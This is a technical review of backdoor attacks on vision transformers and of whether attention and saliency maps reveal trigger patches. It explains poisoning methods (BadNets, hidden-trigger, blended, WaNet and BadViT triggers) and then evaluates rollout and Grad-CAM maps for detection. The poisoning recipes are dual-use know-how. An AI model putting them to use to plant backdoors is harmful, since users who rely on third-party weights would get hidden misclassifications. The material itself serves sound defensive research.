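# Attention on trigger patches in backdoored vision transformers

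## Vision transformers, backdoors and the claim about attention

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that divides an image into square patches and lets the patches exchange information through a calculation called attention. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. The network classifies ordinary images correctly, but assigns any image containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. Since 2022, several research groups have reported that when a small trigger appears in one part of an image, much of the attention that decides the class in a backdoored ViT goes to the patches the trigger covers, and a picture of the attention weights shows where it is.

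This matters in practice because few users train their own vision models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *DetectViT* that ViTs are now the image encoders of most multimodal models, and that practitioners rely on pretrained weights from third parties without knowing how the models were trained. The model already computes its attention weights, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. If attention weights reliably exposed triggers, a user could screen incoming images without access to the training data or any idea what the trigger looks like.

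### From image to tokens

The ViT adapts the transformer, a design from language processing, by feeding it pieces of an image in place of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that most later models follow. Cutting an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Commonly, a 224 by 224 image is cut into 16 by 16 patches, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch then has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image.

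The model adds a class token, which doesn't represent any part of the image, to the 196 patch tokens. The class token starts with the same value for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image at the end must have come from the patch tokens. All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in ViT-Base, which several of the backdoor studies use). Each layer applies attention and then a small network that processes each token separately, and the result of each step is added to the token's current value. After the last layer, a classifier uses only the class token to compute a score for each class.

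Attention is the only operation in this architecture that moves information from one token to another. A trigger in the corner of an image can therefore change the prediction only if attention carries some information about it to the class token. The architecture alone establishes this, but it doesn't determine how large a share of attention the trigger receives or what route the information takes.

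### One attention head

Within a layer, several attention calculations run side by side. Each is an attention head with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies every token by three of these matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for each token. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}$$

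Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in ViT-Base), and the sum runs over all 197 tokens. This normalization, called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so each weight is a share. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its share:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

If a head spread its attention evenly, each token would receive 1/197, about half a percent. The exponential can make the shares very uneven. Suppose 196 of the tokens have equal scores and one token's score is higher by $s$. That token's share is then $e^s/(e^s + 196)$, which reaches one half at $s \approx 5.3$ and nine tenths at $s \approx 7.5$. Because the total is fixed, any attention a patch gains is taken from the other tokens. A pattern whose key matches the class token's query very well can in principle take nearly all of a head's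 attention, wherever it lies in the image. A convolutional network (CNN), the older standard design for images, has no comparable weights. Each of its units responds to a small neighbourhood in the layer below.

The class token's row of $A$ matters most here. Huang and colleagues take the class token's attention weights on the patches and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives one distribution over the image for each head in each layer. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 distributions per image. These can differ a great deal, and "the attention map" of an image always depends on how one selects or combines them.

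### Planting a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the method that later attacks build on. The attacker takes a fraction of the training images, pastes the trigger onto them, changes their labels to the target class and puts them into the training set. Training then runs as usual. Because the trigger always predicts the label on the poisoned images, training strengthens whatever weights detect it. In the paper's best-known example, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network learned to classify stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It gave the same label, with 95% confidence, to a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a Post-it note attached.

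Two figures describe such an attack. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy is the percentage of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants clean accuracy to match that of an honestly trained model, because a user who tests the model will look at it first. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, a backdoor that made the model misclassify one chosen digit as another raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, too small an increase for an ordinary validation test to detect.

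Attack success rates are not always comparable across studies. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues) counts only images from one source class that flip to one target class, while many other experiments paste the trigger on images of every class. The rate is also often well below 100%. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examined public ViTs, and some with 1% of their training data poisoned reached only about 40 to 70%. Such a model still classifies many triggered images correctly, so averaging all of their attention maps mixes successful attacks with failed ones.

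### Four triggers

The trigger in *BadNets* is a visible patch. For an image $x$, a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is $x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$, where $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A person who looked through the poisoned training images could notice both the patch and the wrong labels.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed these two giveaways. Their attacker starts with a source image, pastes the trigger on it to get $\tilde{s}$, and picks an ordinary image $t$ of the target class. The attacker then searches for a poisoned image $z$ that looks like $t$ but produces nearly the same internal features $f$ as the patched source image:

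$$\min_z \; \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 16$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, $z$ looks like a normal picture of the target class, and the attacker labels it that way. A classifier trained on these images learns to assign that region of feature space to the target class, and at test time an image with the real trigger lands in the same region. The trigger itself never appears in the training images. It usually measures 30 by 30 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, under 2% of the area. It overlaps between four and nine of the 196 patches in a ViT's grid, depending on its position, so those patches would receive between 2 and 5% of the total attention if attention were spread evenly.

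*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hidden-trigger attack does not work on networks trained from scratch, a limitation that shapes much of the evidence on ViTs. Researchers therefore use the attack on a pretrained network, training only the last layer on the poisoned data and keeping the rest, the backbone, frozen. Subramanya and colleagues do this in their main ViT experiments, with 600 poisoned images per attack, about 0.05% of the training set. The backbone contains all the attention layers, so the attention weights for any given image are exactly the same before and after the attack.

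Two other triggers have no specific location in the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, faintly blended a whole picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the image to produce $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the added picture, $x$ is the original image and $\alpha$ is the blending strength. A low $\alpha$ keeps the poisoned training images inconspicuous, and the attacker can raise it at test time to make the attack succeed more often.

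In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) used a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger, without adding any content. They draw random shifts for a coarse grid of control points (4 by 4 in their experiments), interpolate them into a smooth field over the image, and move each pixel accordingly. People asked to tell altered images from unaltered ones were wrong on 28% of the WaNet set, compared with at most 8% for the older triggers tested. Networks given standard training on the warped images tended to learn small pixel artifacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. To prevent this, they also trained on correctly labeled images with perturbed versions of the warp, so that only the exact warp activates the backdoor.

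Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, found that both patch triggers and whole-image triggers work on ViTs, and that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs. The distinction matters for attention because a whole-image trigger, such as a blended picture or a warp, affects all 196 patches and leaves no small set for attention to concentrate on.

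### The claim and its parts

The idea that triggers seize attention came to vision research from work on language models. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) examined backdoored, or "trojaned", text classifiers built on the language model BERT. In one example, an attention head that had focused on the word "brilliant" in a review shifted to the trigger word "entirely" when it was added to the text. Later that year, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) reported the same pattern in ViTs as well as BERTs in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, and wrote that the trigger token "kidnaps" the attention weights.

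The more recent *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that once a trigger is active, all attention goes to trigger-related features and the harmless parts of the image contribute almost nothing to the output. *DetectViT*, by the same team, is more careful. It describes a prominent patch completely taking over nearly all heads, but a faint blended trigger doing so only partially and unevenly. Subramanya and colleagues reason that because the trigger alone is responsible for the wrong prediction, a good explanation method should highlight it.

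The strong form of the claim is that the trigger patch captures the class token's attention, that this capture causes the misclassification, and that an attention map therefore reveals the trigger. Each of these three assertions, about concentration, causation and localization, could be true while the others are false.

The concentration of attention on a trigger can be measured as $\sum_{j \in T} \tilde{a}_j$, where $T$ is the set of patches that hold the trigger and $\tilde{a}_j$ is the class token's rescaled weight on patch $j$, for a stated head and layer or a stated average. A high value means little unless it is compared with the values for the same patches without the trigger, a harmless sticker in the same place, and the same triggered image in a clean model, since a bright square on a dull background may draw attention in any ViT. How the trigger was made also matters. *You Are Catching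 My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) argues that self-attention makes ViTs more sensitive to patch triggers than CNNs are. Its attack, BadViT, optimizes the patch to draw high attention, so concentration on a BadViT trigger is weak evidence about triggers that were not designed to do so.

A large attention weight on the trigger does not show that attention causes the backdoored prediction, because the weight alone does not determine how much a patch influences the output. The head sums the products $A_{ij} v_j$, and *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a study of language transformers, points out that analyzing only the weights ignores the size of the vectors they multiply. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 1 adds less to the output than a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10. Other patch tokens can also take up information about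 the trigger in early layers, and the class token can then get it from them without ever giving much weight to the trigger's own position. To show that attention causes the prediction, an experimenter has to change something inside the model, such as a head's output or a token's activations, and check whether the prediction changes. Removing the trigger from the image is not enough, because a backdoored model's prediction then reverts whatever the mechanism was.

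Localization concerns a user who does not know whether there is a trigger or where it might be. Every attention map has a brightest region, even on clean images, so the test must measure how often that region coincides with the trigger over many triggered images, and how often an equally bright region appears in clean ones. Showing that the trigger lights up in images chosen because they contain one is not enough. A map could pass this test even if attention were only a by-product of the backdoor. It could also fail when attention was the true cause, for instance if only two or three of 144 heads were responsible and averaging over all the heads hid their effect. Blended and warped triggers leave no distinct region to find, and Karayalçin and colleagues note that defences which look for outliers in attention maps work well only against patches.

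## How attention maps and saliency maps are computed

A saliency map is any picture that scores the parts of an image by their importance to a prediction. Researchers can reduce ViT-Base's 144 attention matrices to one picture in several ways. Some methods use only the attention weights, while others also use gradients, which measure how much a class score would change if some internal quantity changed slightly. For the same model and triggered image, one method can put nearly all the weight on the trigger while another puts none there.

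### Attention within one layer

Let token 0 be the class token and tokens 1 to $N$ the patches, and let $A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The simplest map is the class token's own row in a single head, rescaled over the patches:

$$\tilde a^{(\ell,h)}_j = \frac{A^{(\ell,h)}_{0j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} A^{(\ell,h)}_{0m}}$$

Attention maps show the exact weights the model used, though they leave out the value vectors, as *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) notes. A peak in layer 12 marks a position the class token attended to, but the information at that position may have come from elsewhere in the image through earlier layers.

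Yuan and colleagues use a different quantity in BadViT. For an image of $K$ patches, they average the attention that patch $j$ receives from all the patches in a layer:

$$r^{(\ell)}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A^{(\ell)}_{ij}$$

The attack optimizes the trigger to maximize this average, summed over all layers. The average can differ widely from class-token attention. If the class token gives the trigger patch a weight of 0.7 while the 196 patches spread their attention evenly, the trigger's average received attention rises only from 0.5% to 0.9%, even with the class token included. Conversely, every patch could attend to the trigger while the class token gives it no weight.

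Averaging over heads also weakens a strong signal. If one head of twelve gives a trigger patch an attention weight of 0.9 and the other eleven attend evenly, the average weight on that patch is about 0.08. This is still about sixteen times an even share, so the patch would be bright on the map, but a reader couldn't tell that one head had attended to almost nothing else.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to follow attention back through the layers to the input. They worked on language models, but the method carries over to images unchanged. It begins by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$. To account for the skip connection, through which a token keeps its own value from layer to layer, Abnar and Zuidema add an identity matrix $I$, and halve the sum so that each row still adds up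 to 1:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{0j}$ is the sum of the weights of all routes by which information could travel from patch $j$ to the class token, where the weight of a route is the product of the weights of its steps. The map is the class token's row of $R$ without its first entry.

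To test whether rollout improves on raw attention, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the input words by how much replacing each one with a placeholder changed the probability of the correct answer, then compared this ranking with those from raw attention and rollout. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation for the last layer was 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, where they compared attention with input gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warn that rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions.

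One of these assumptions is the equal mix of attention and identity. Rollout gives each a weight of one half, even though the attention output in a real layer may be much larger or smaller than the input it is added to. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the small network after attention (the MLP), which can amplify or erase what a token holds. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats "information flow" in rollout as a property of the multiplied matrices, not as a description of how the model's hidden states evolve. The formula also doesn't refer to a class, so rollout gives the same map for "stop sign" and "speed limit" and cannot separate evidence for the attacker's class from evidence for the original one.

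### A two-layer example

An example model has two layers, one head and four tokens: the class token, two ordinary patches and a trigger patch. In both layers, the class token gives 0.1 of its attention to itself, 0.1 to each ordinary patch and 0.7 to the trigger. Each patch attends only to itself. Rescaling the class token's raw attention to sum to 1 over the three patches gives the trigger 0.7/0.9, or 77.8%.

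For rollout, mixing in the identity turns the class token's row into (0.55, 0.05, 0.05, 0.35), in the order just given. The patches' rows stay as they are. Multiplying the two layers gives:

$$0.55 \times (0.55,\ 0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.35) + (0,\ 0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.35) = (0.3025,\ 0.0775,\ 0.0775,\ 0.5425)$$

The patch values sum to 0.6975, and the trigger accounts for 0.5425 of that, which is again 77.8%. Rollout doesn't change this share because the patches haven't exchanged any information.

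If the ordinary patches instead attend only to the trigger in layer one, each is half itself and half trigger after mixing. Half of the 0.05 that the class token takes from each of them in layer two therefore counts towards the trigger. The trigger's entry rises to 0.5925 and its share to 84.9%, although the class token's own attention is the same as before.

The difference is larger when the class token never attends to the trigger. Suppose it gives 0.1 to itself and 0.45 to each ordinary patch in both layers, while the ordinary patches still attend to the trigger in layer one. Raw class-token attention on the trigger is then zero, but rollout gives the trigger 32.3% because it includes the indirect route through the ordinary patches. Rollout does not show whether that route carried anything useful. If the trigger's value vector were zero, attention would carry nothing from it, and rollout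 would still give it 32.3%.

### Weighting attention by gradients

In the study by Subramanya and colleagues, the transformer maps come from a gradient-based variant of rollout in a public code repository called vit-explain. The repository's documentation, *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, presents the variant as its developers' own attempt to improve on rollout, which shows where attention went but not whether the model used those places for its decision. Orobix's *vit_explainability*, a software module that follows the same recipe, gives the steps in full:

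1. Run the image through the model and store the attention matrix of every head in the chosen layers.
2. Pick a class $c$, by default the one the model predicts, and compute the gradient of its score $y_c$ with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient, average the products over the heads and set negative results to zero:

$$E^{(\ell)} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\right)$$

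4. Set the smallest 90% of the entries of $E^{(\ell)}$ to zero, to remove noise.
5. Add the identity, halve the sum and normalize.
6. Multiply the layers together as in ordinary rollout, take the class token's row and divide it by its largest entry.

The gradient brings in part of what rollout leaves out. Because a head's output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, the gradient with respect to one weight is

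$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

A patch with a negligible value vector therefore gets a negligible gradient, however much attention it receives. Everything after the head, including the later MLPs, also affects $\partial y_c / \partial o_i$.

In the two-layer example, suppose again that the patches attend only to themselves. For the attacker's class, suppose the gradient is 1 for the class token's weight on the trigger, 0.2 for its weights on the ordinary patches and 0 for its weight on itself. The products are then 0.7 for the trigger and 0.02 for each of the two ordinary patches, which raises the trigger's share of the map from 77.8% to 94.6%. For the image's original class, suppose the gradient is −1 for the trigger and 1 for each ordinary patch. The trigger's product is −0.7, which step 3 sets to zero, so the whole map falls on the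 ordinary patches even though the forward pass is the same. Both calculations omit the trimming in step 4.

The default map explains the predicted class, so a user screening images doesn't need to know the attacker's class. If the attack succeeds, the predicted class is the attacker's, and the default map is the relevant one. If the attack fails, the map explains a different class, which is another reason not to average successful and failed attacks together.

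Gradient weighting also has weaknesses. If negative values are removed only after averaging over heads, a head that supports the class can cancel one that opposes it. The method also underestimates routes through intermediate patches. The gradient of a layer-one weight already reflects how much the class token later takes from the intermediate patch, and multiplying the matrices applies that later weight again. If the later weight is 0.1, the route's contribution is multiplied by 0.1 roughly twice. Finally, a gradient describes only the effect of a small change in a weight, while removing the trigger is a large change.

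Two details in Orobix's code make its maps differ from the formula. The normalization in step 5 should divide each row by its own sum, but the code divides each column by the row sum of the matching token, so patches that attend strongly to others lose weight in the map. The code also stores attention matrices in forward order and gradients in backward order, then pairs the two lists without reversing either. By default it uses four of the twelve layers, so it combines the seventh layer's attention with the twelfth layer's gradients. Only the class token feeds the classifier after the twelfth layer, so the gradients there are zero in every patch's row. The mismatch therefore removes all of the seventh layer's attention between patches from the map. Despite these differences, the maps can still highlight a trigger.

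### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM dates from 2017, and its developers built it for CNNs. The last convolutional layer of a CNN produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 ends with a 7 by 7 grid. Writing $F^k_{uv}$ for the value of feature $k$ at position $(u,v)$ and $Z$ for the number of positions, Grad-CAM first finds how much each feature matters to class $c$, and then adds up the feature maps with those weights:

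$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F^k_{uv}}, \qquad M^c_{uv} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k F^k_{uv}\right)$$

A Grad-CAM map depends on the class, as gradient-weighted rollout does, and leaves out evidence against that class. Grad-CAM averages each feature's gradient over the whole grid, so a feature that matters only at the trigger but also appears in the background gets the same weight in both places. The map is also coarse. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so a 30-pixel trigger can fall within one cell or straddle four.

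Grad-CAM also works on ViTs if one arranges the patch tokens of a late layer in a grid and treats them as feature maps. Subramanya and colleagues used Grad-CAM for CNNs but gradient-weighted rollout for transformers, so their comparison changes both the architecture and the method of computing the maps.

### Tests of faithfulness

A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that influence the prediction. The usual test is deletion, which removes patches from the highest-ranked down and records the model's confidence after each step. A lower area under the confidence curve is better, because removing the most influential patches first should make confidence fall early. Insertion restores patches to an empty image in the same order, so a higher area is better.

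*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests a map by removing an image's 196 patches one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The map's score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, while three methods that take the class into account scored 0.34 to 0.38. The gap was much wider on VOC scenes with two classes of object, where rollout scored 0.15 and the others 0.40 to 0.46. A triggered image resembles those scenes because it contains evidence for both the original class and the attacker's, and plain rollout cannot tell them apart.

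Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much of the advantage of gradient methods comes from knowing the class. They tested seven kinds of map on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. For a fair comparison with rollout, they also made versions of the gradient maps that average over all three classes. They removed patches either by painting them black or by masking them inside the attention calculation, so that no other token could read them. The areas under the deletion curve were as follows (lower is better):

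| Order of removal | Black fill, map for one class | Attention masking, map for one class | Attention masking, no specific class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Last-layer attention | – | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.413 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.475 |

With attention masking, gradient-weighted rollout is clearly better than random when it explains one class, but no better than raw last-layer attention when averaged over classes. This suggests that the gradient mostly adds information about the class. With black fill, even the best maps are barely better than a random order. The model classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, so the exact ranking may not hold for stronger classifiers.

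The fill also affects results outside medical scans. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine ways of filling in removed pixels over 6,000 maps from a ViT, and found that the deletion ranking depended too much on the fill to be reliable. A black or blurred square is a new visual pattern, and the model may react to it. The problem is worse in backdoored models, since a white fill could activate a backdoor whose trigger is a white square.

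Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared rollout on a ViT with Grad-CAM on other architectures, much as the backdoor studies do. Their models classified defects on semiconductor wafers. When they replaced removed pixels with zeros, a small ViT with rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, while two CNNs and a Swin transformer, all with Grad-CAM, had areas between 0.432 and 0.525 (lower is better). With RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image many times and needs no access to the model's interior, all the models had areas of about 0.1, so the gap came mainly from the maps rather than the models. With a blurred fill, the order of the architectures reversed.

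*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent comparisons, tested 13 methods on eight architectures with 1,000 ImageNet images. On ViT-Base, rollout was the most stable method, scoring 0.09 for sensitivity to small changes in the image, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But its maps were nearly flat, and their peak fell inside the box around the object on 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random point. The study also used a common measure of faithfulness, the correlation between the importance a map assigns to random groups of pixels and the effect of altering them. The averages for all methods and architectures lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). A poor score on this measure is therefore weak evidence against any particular map.

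Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, had already found that common measures fail to separate some leading methods from random maps. One reason is that deletion is cumulative: by the time it reaches the low-ranked pixels, the high-ranked ones are gone. Their alternative sorts the pixels into $K$ equal groups by importance and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. For every pair of groups it then checks whether the group with the higher total importance $s$ also causes at least as large a drop in confidence:

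$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here group $i$ ranks above group $j$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if the drops agree with that order and −1 if they don't. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a wrongly ordered pair lowers it more when the map gives the two groups very different values. Across ten methods and three ViTs, Wu and colleagues found that attention maps were markedly more faithful when they used gradients and when they combined several layers, both of which gradient-weighted rollout does.

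These tests check whether highlighted regions matter to the model. For triggers, it is equally important to check whether a map would highlight a conspicuous pattern that doesn't matter to the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained CNNs to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the images of each class, and in the third, it was absent from training. The networks in the first condition learned to rely on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well they separated the classes (1 is perfect), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

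The maps barely reflected this. Five gradient and relevance methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. Its presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance they gave that area, and whether it had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, rollout or any transformer, so the result may not extend to them. In a small demonstration, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained a model to associate a white square in the corner with the class "automobile". Grad-CAM exposed this shortcut better than a plain gradient map did in images without the square. Such images are a useful check because the map can't highlight the corner just because a square stands out there. But the check works only if the trigger always appears in the same place, and attackers can paste a patch trigger anywhere.

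## What attention maps of backdoored transformers show

Two studies offer the most detailed evidence from inspected maps. Subramanya and colleagues measured how much the brightest part of a map overlaps the trigger, and found much more overlap in transformers than in CNNs. Yuan and colleagues compared where attention falls for three simple triggers before designing their own. Attention shifted towards only one of the three, but all three backdoors worked.

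### Locating a hidden trigger

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) first reported the localization results, and the version published in 2024 repeats them and adds further attacks and architectures. The experiments use the hidden-trigger attack on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The team took ten random pairs of source and target classes, such as unicycle and partridge, from Saha and colleagues and poisoned a separate model for each.

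Each attack uses 600 poisoned images and a trigger of 30 by 30 pixels, made by enlarging a random 4 by 4 grid of colours into a blurry square. Unlike BadViT's trigger, this one is not optimized to attract attention.

For every triggered test image, Subramanya and colleagues computed a map for the class the model predicted, using gradient-weighted rollout for transformers and Grad-CAM for CNNs. They smoothed the map by adding up its values within a sliding window, and placed a box the size of the trigger where the total was highest. They then measured the overlap between this box and the trigger as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. The averages over the ten pairs were:

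| Model | Type | IoU | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.66 | 81.6% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 0.47 | 61.4% |
| PatchConv | CNN with a final attention layer | 0.27 | 38.4% |
| VGG16 | CNN | 0.19 | 55.0% |
| ResNet18 | CNN | 0.07 | 41.8% |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 0.039 | 34.8% |

CaiT is a deeper variant of the ViT with extra layers at the end for the class token's attention. The two versions of the study report the same IoU for CaiT but different attack success rates and clean accuracies, so the IoU may come from a slightly different model than the attack success rate.

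An IoU of 0.47 sounds like a near miss, but the measure is strict. If one 30-pixel square lies $d$ pixels to the right of another and $d$ pixels below it, their IoU is

$$\frac{(30-d)^2}{1800-(30-d)^2}$$

With $d = 6$ this is 576/1224, or 0.47. Six pixels is less than half the width of a ViT patch, so a box with that error is accurate enough for most purposes. If the trigger and the box were both placed at random, the average would be about 0.014. ViT-Base scores far above that, while ResNet50 is not much above it.

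An average of 0.47 could come from attention maps that partly overlap the trigger on every image, or from maps that match it exactly on 47% of images and miss it completely on the rest. The difference matters a lot to a user who has to judge a single image, but the published averages don't show which case applies.

Failed attacks probably account for some of the misses. On ViT-Base, Subramanya and colleagues report that the trigger sent 61.4% of source images to the target class, while 21.4% kept their original class and the remaining 17% went to some other class. For more than a third of triggered images, the map therefore explained a class other than the attacker's. The study doesn't say whether the average leaves these images out. If it includes them and they all score zero, the average for successful attacks alone would be 0.47/0.614, or 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.81 for CaiT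 and 0.70 for PatchConv. These are upper limits, but they suggest that the three models with attention may differ more in how often the attack works than in how well their maps locate the trigger when it does. The correction raises the averages for the CNNs much less, and even VGG16 would reach only 0.35.

The IoU also depends on a single box. In one example from the 2022 version, the Grad-CAM map of a ResNet50 partly highlighted the trigger, but it highlighted the main object more strongly, and the box landed there. A map can therefore partly highlight the trigger and still score zero.

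The example images match the averages. On ViT-Base, the box falls on the trigger, and covering that area usually restores the original class. The box tends to fall elsewhere on ResNet50. The attack had succeeded on all of these examples, so they show the best case for a map.

### The same attention before and after poisoning

The main limit of this study is the frozen backbone: raw attention maps and plain rollout are identical in the clean and the poisoned model, because the attention weights are the same. Only the last linear layer, trained for ten epochs, differs. Let $z(x)$ be the final value of the class token for image $x$. The score for class $c$ is then

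$$y_c = w_c \cdot z(x) + b_c$$

and poisoning can change only $w_c$ and $b_c$.

Gradient-weighted rollout can differ between the two models, because the gradients depend on $w_c$:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}} = w_c \cdot \frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}$$

The derivative on the right depends only on the image and the frozen backbone, so poisoning can affect the map only through $w_c$. This can still change the map a lot. On an image of a unicycle with the trigger, the poisoned model predicts "partridge", so its default map uses the partridge weights, while the clean model's map uses the weights for its own prediction. The poisons also strongly influence the partridge weights, because ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and the 600 poisons therefore make up roughly a third of the images with the target label.

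This design can't show that poisoning draws attention to the trigger, but it does show that a backdoor can work without any change in attention. The clean and poisoned ViT-Base models apply identical attention weights to identical images. Yet the 2022 version gives an attack success rate of 0% for all the clean models, while the poisoned ViT-Base assigned 70% of unicycle images containing the trigger to "partridge". The share of attention that the trigger's patches receive is therefore not enough to produce the attacker's class. The last layer also has to map the resulting class token to that class.

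The frozen class token must also have carried information about the trigger before anyone poisoned the model, because otherwise the last layer would have had nothing to learn from. Subramanya and colleagues tested this more directly by pasting patches onto half of the ImageNet images and training a linear classifier to tell the patched images from the others. ViT gave the highest accuracy, and ResMLP, a network that mixes patches without attention, did worse. The team doesn't regard the experiment as conclusive, and their text and caption contradict each other on whether VGG16 did well or badly. Still, the result fits the idea that an ordinary pretrained ViT readily passes on information about a small pasted patch.

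Two easy controls would help to separate the effect of poisoning from the salience of a coloured square. One is the map for "partridge" on the same triggered image, computed with the clean last layer. The other is the poisoned model's map for a similar square that isn't the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues report neither, but *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of backdoor triggers, compared clean and backdoored CNNs on triggered images. The maps of most of the backdoored networks focused on the trigger, while those of the clean networks did not.

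Training a model from scratch on poisoned data would allow its attention layers to adapt. The supplement to the published study includes such an experiment, using BadNets instead of the hidden-trigger attack and averaging results over five pairs. After 50 epochs, the attack success rate was 98.4% for ViT-Small and 89.2% for ResMLP. But the supplement reports only accuracies and attack rates for this experiment, not attention maps or IoU, so it doesn't show where the trained models attend.

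Two members of the same team also worked on a more relevant study, *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a ViT-Base without labels on about 127,000 images, 0.5% of which contained a trigger of 50 by 50 pixels, so the backbone itself learned the backdoor. They then used Grad-CAM to look for the poisoned images. Because Grad-CAM needs classes, they grouped the images into 1,000 clusters by their features and used these as classes. They cut out the 60 by 60 pixel square with the highest values in an image's map, pasted it onto 1,000 other images, and counted how many of these moved to the first image's cluster. A square that contains the trigger should move many of them.

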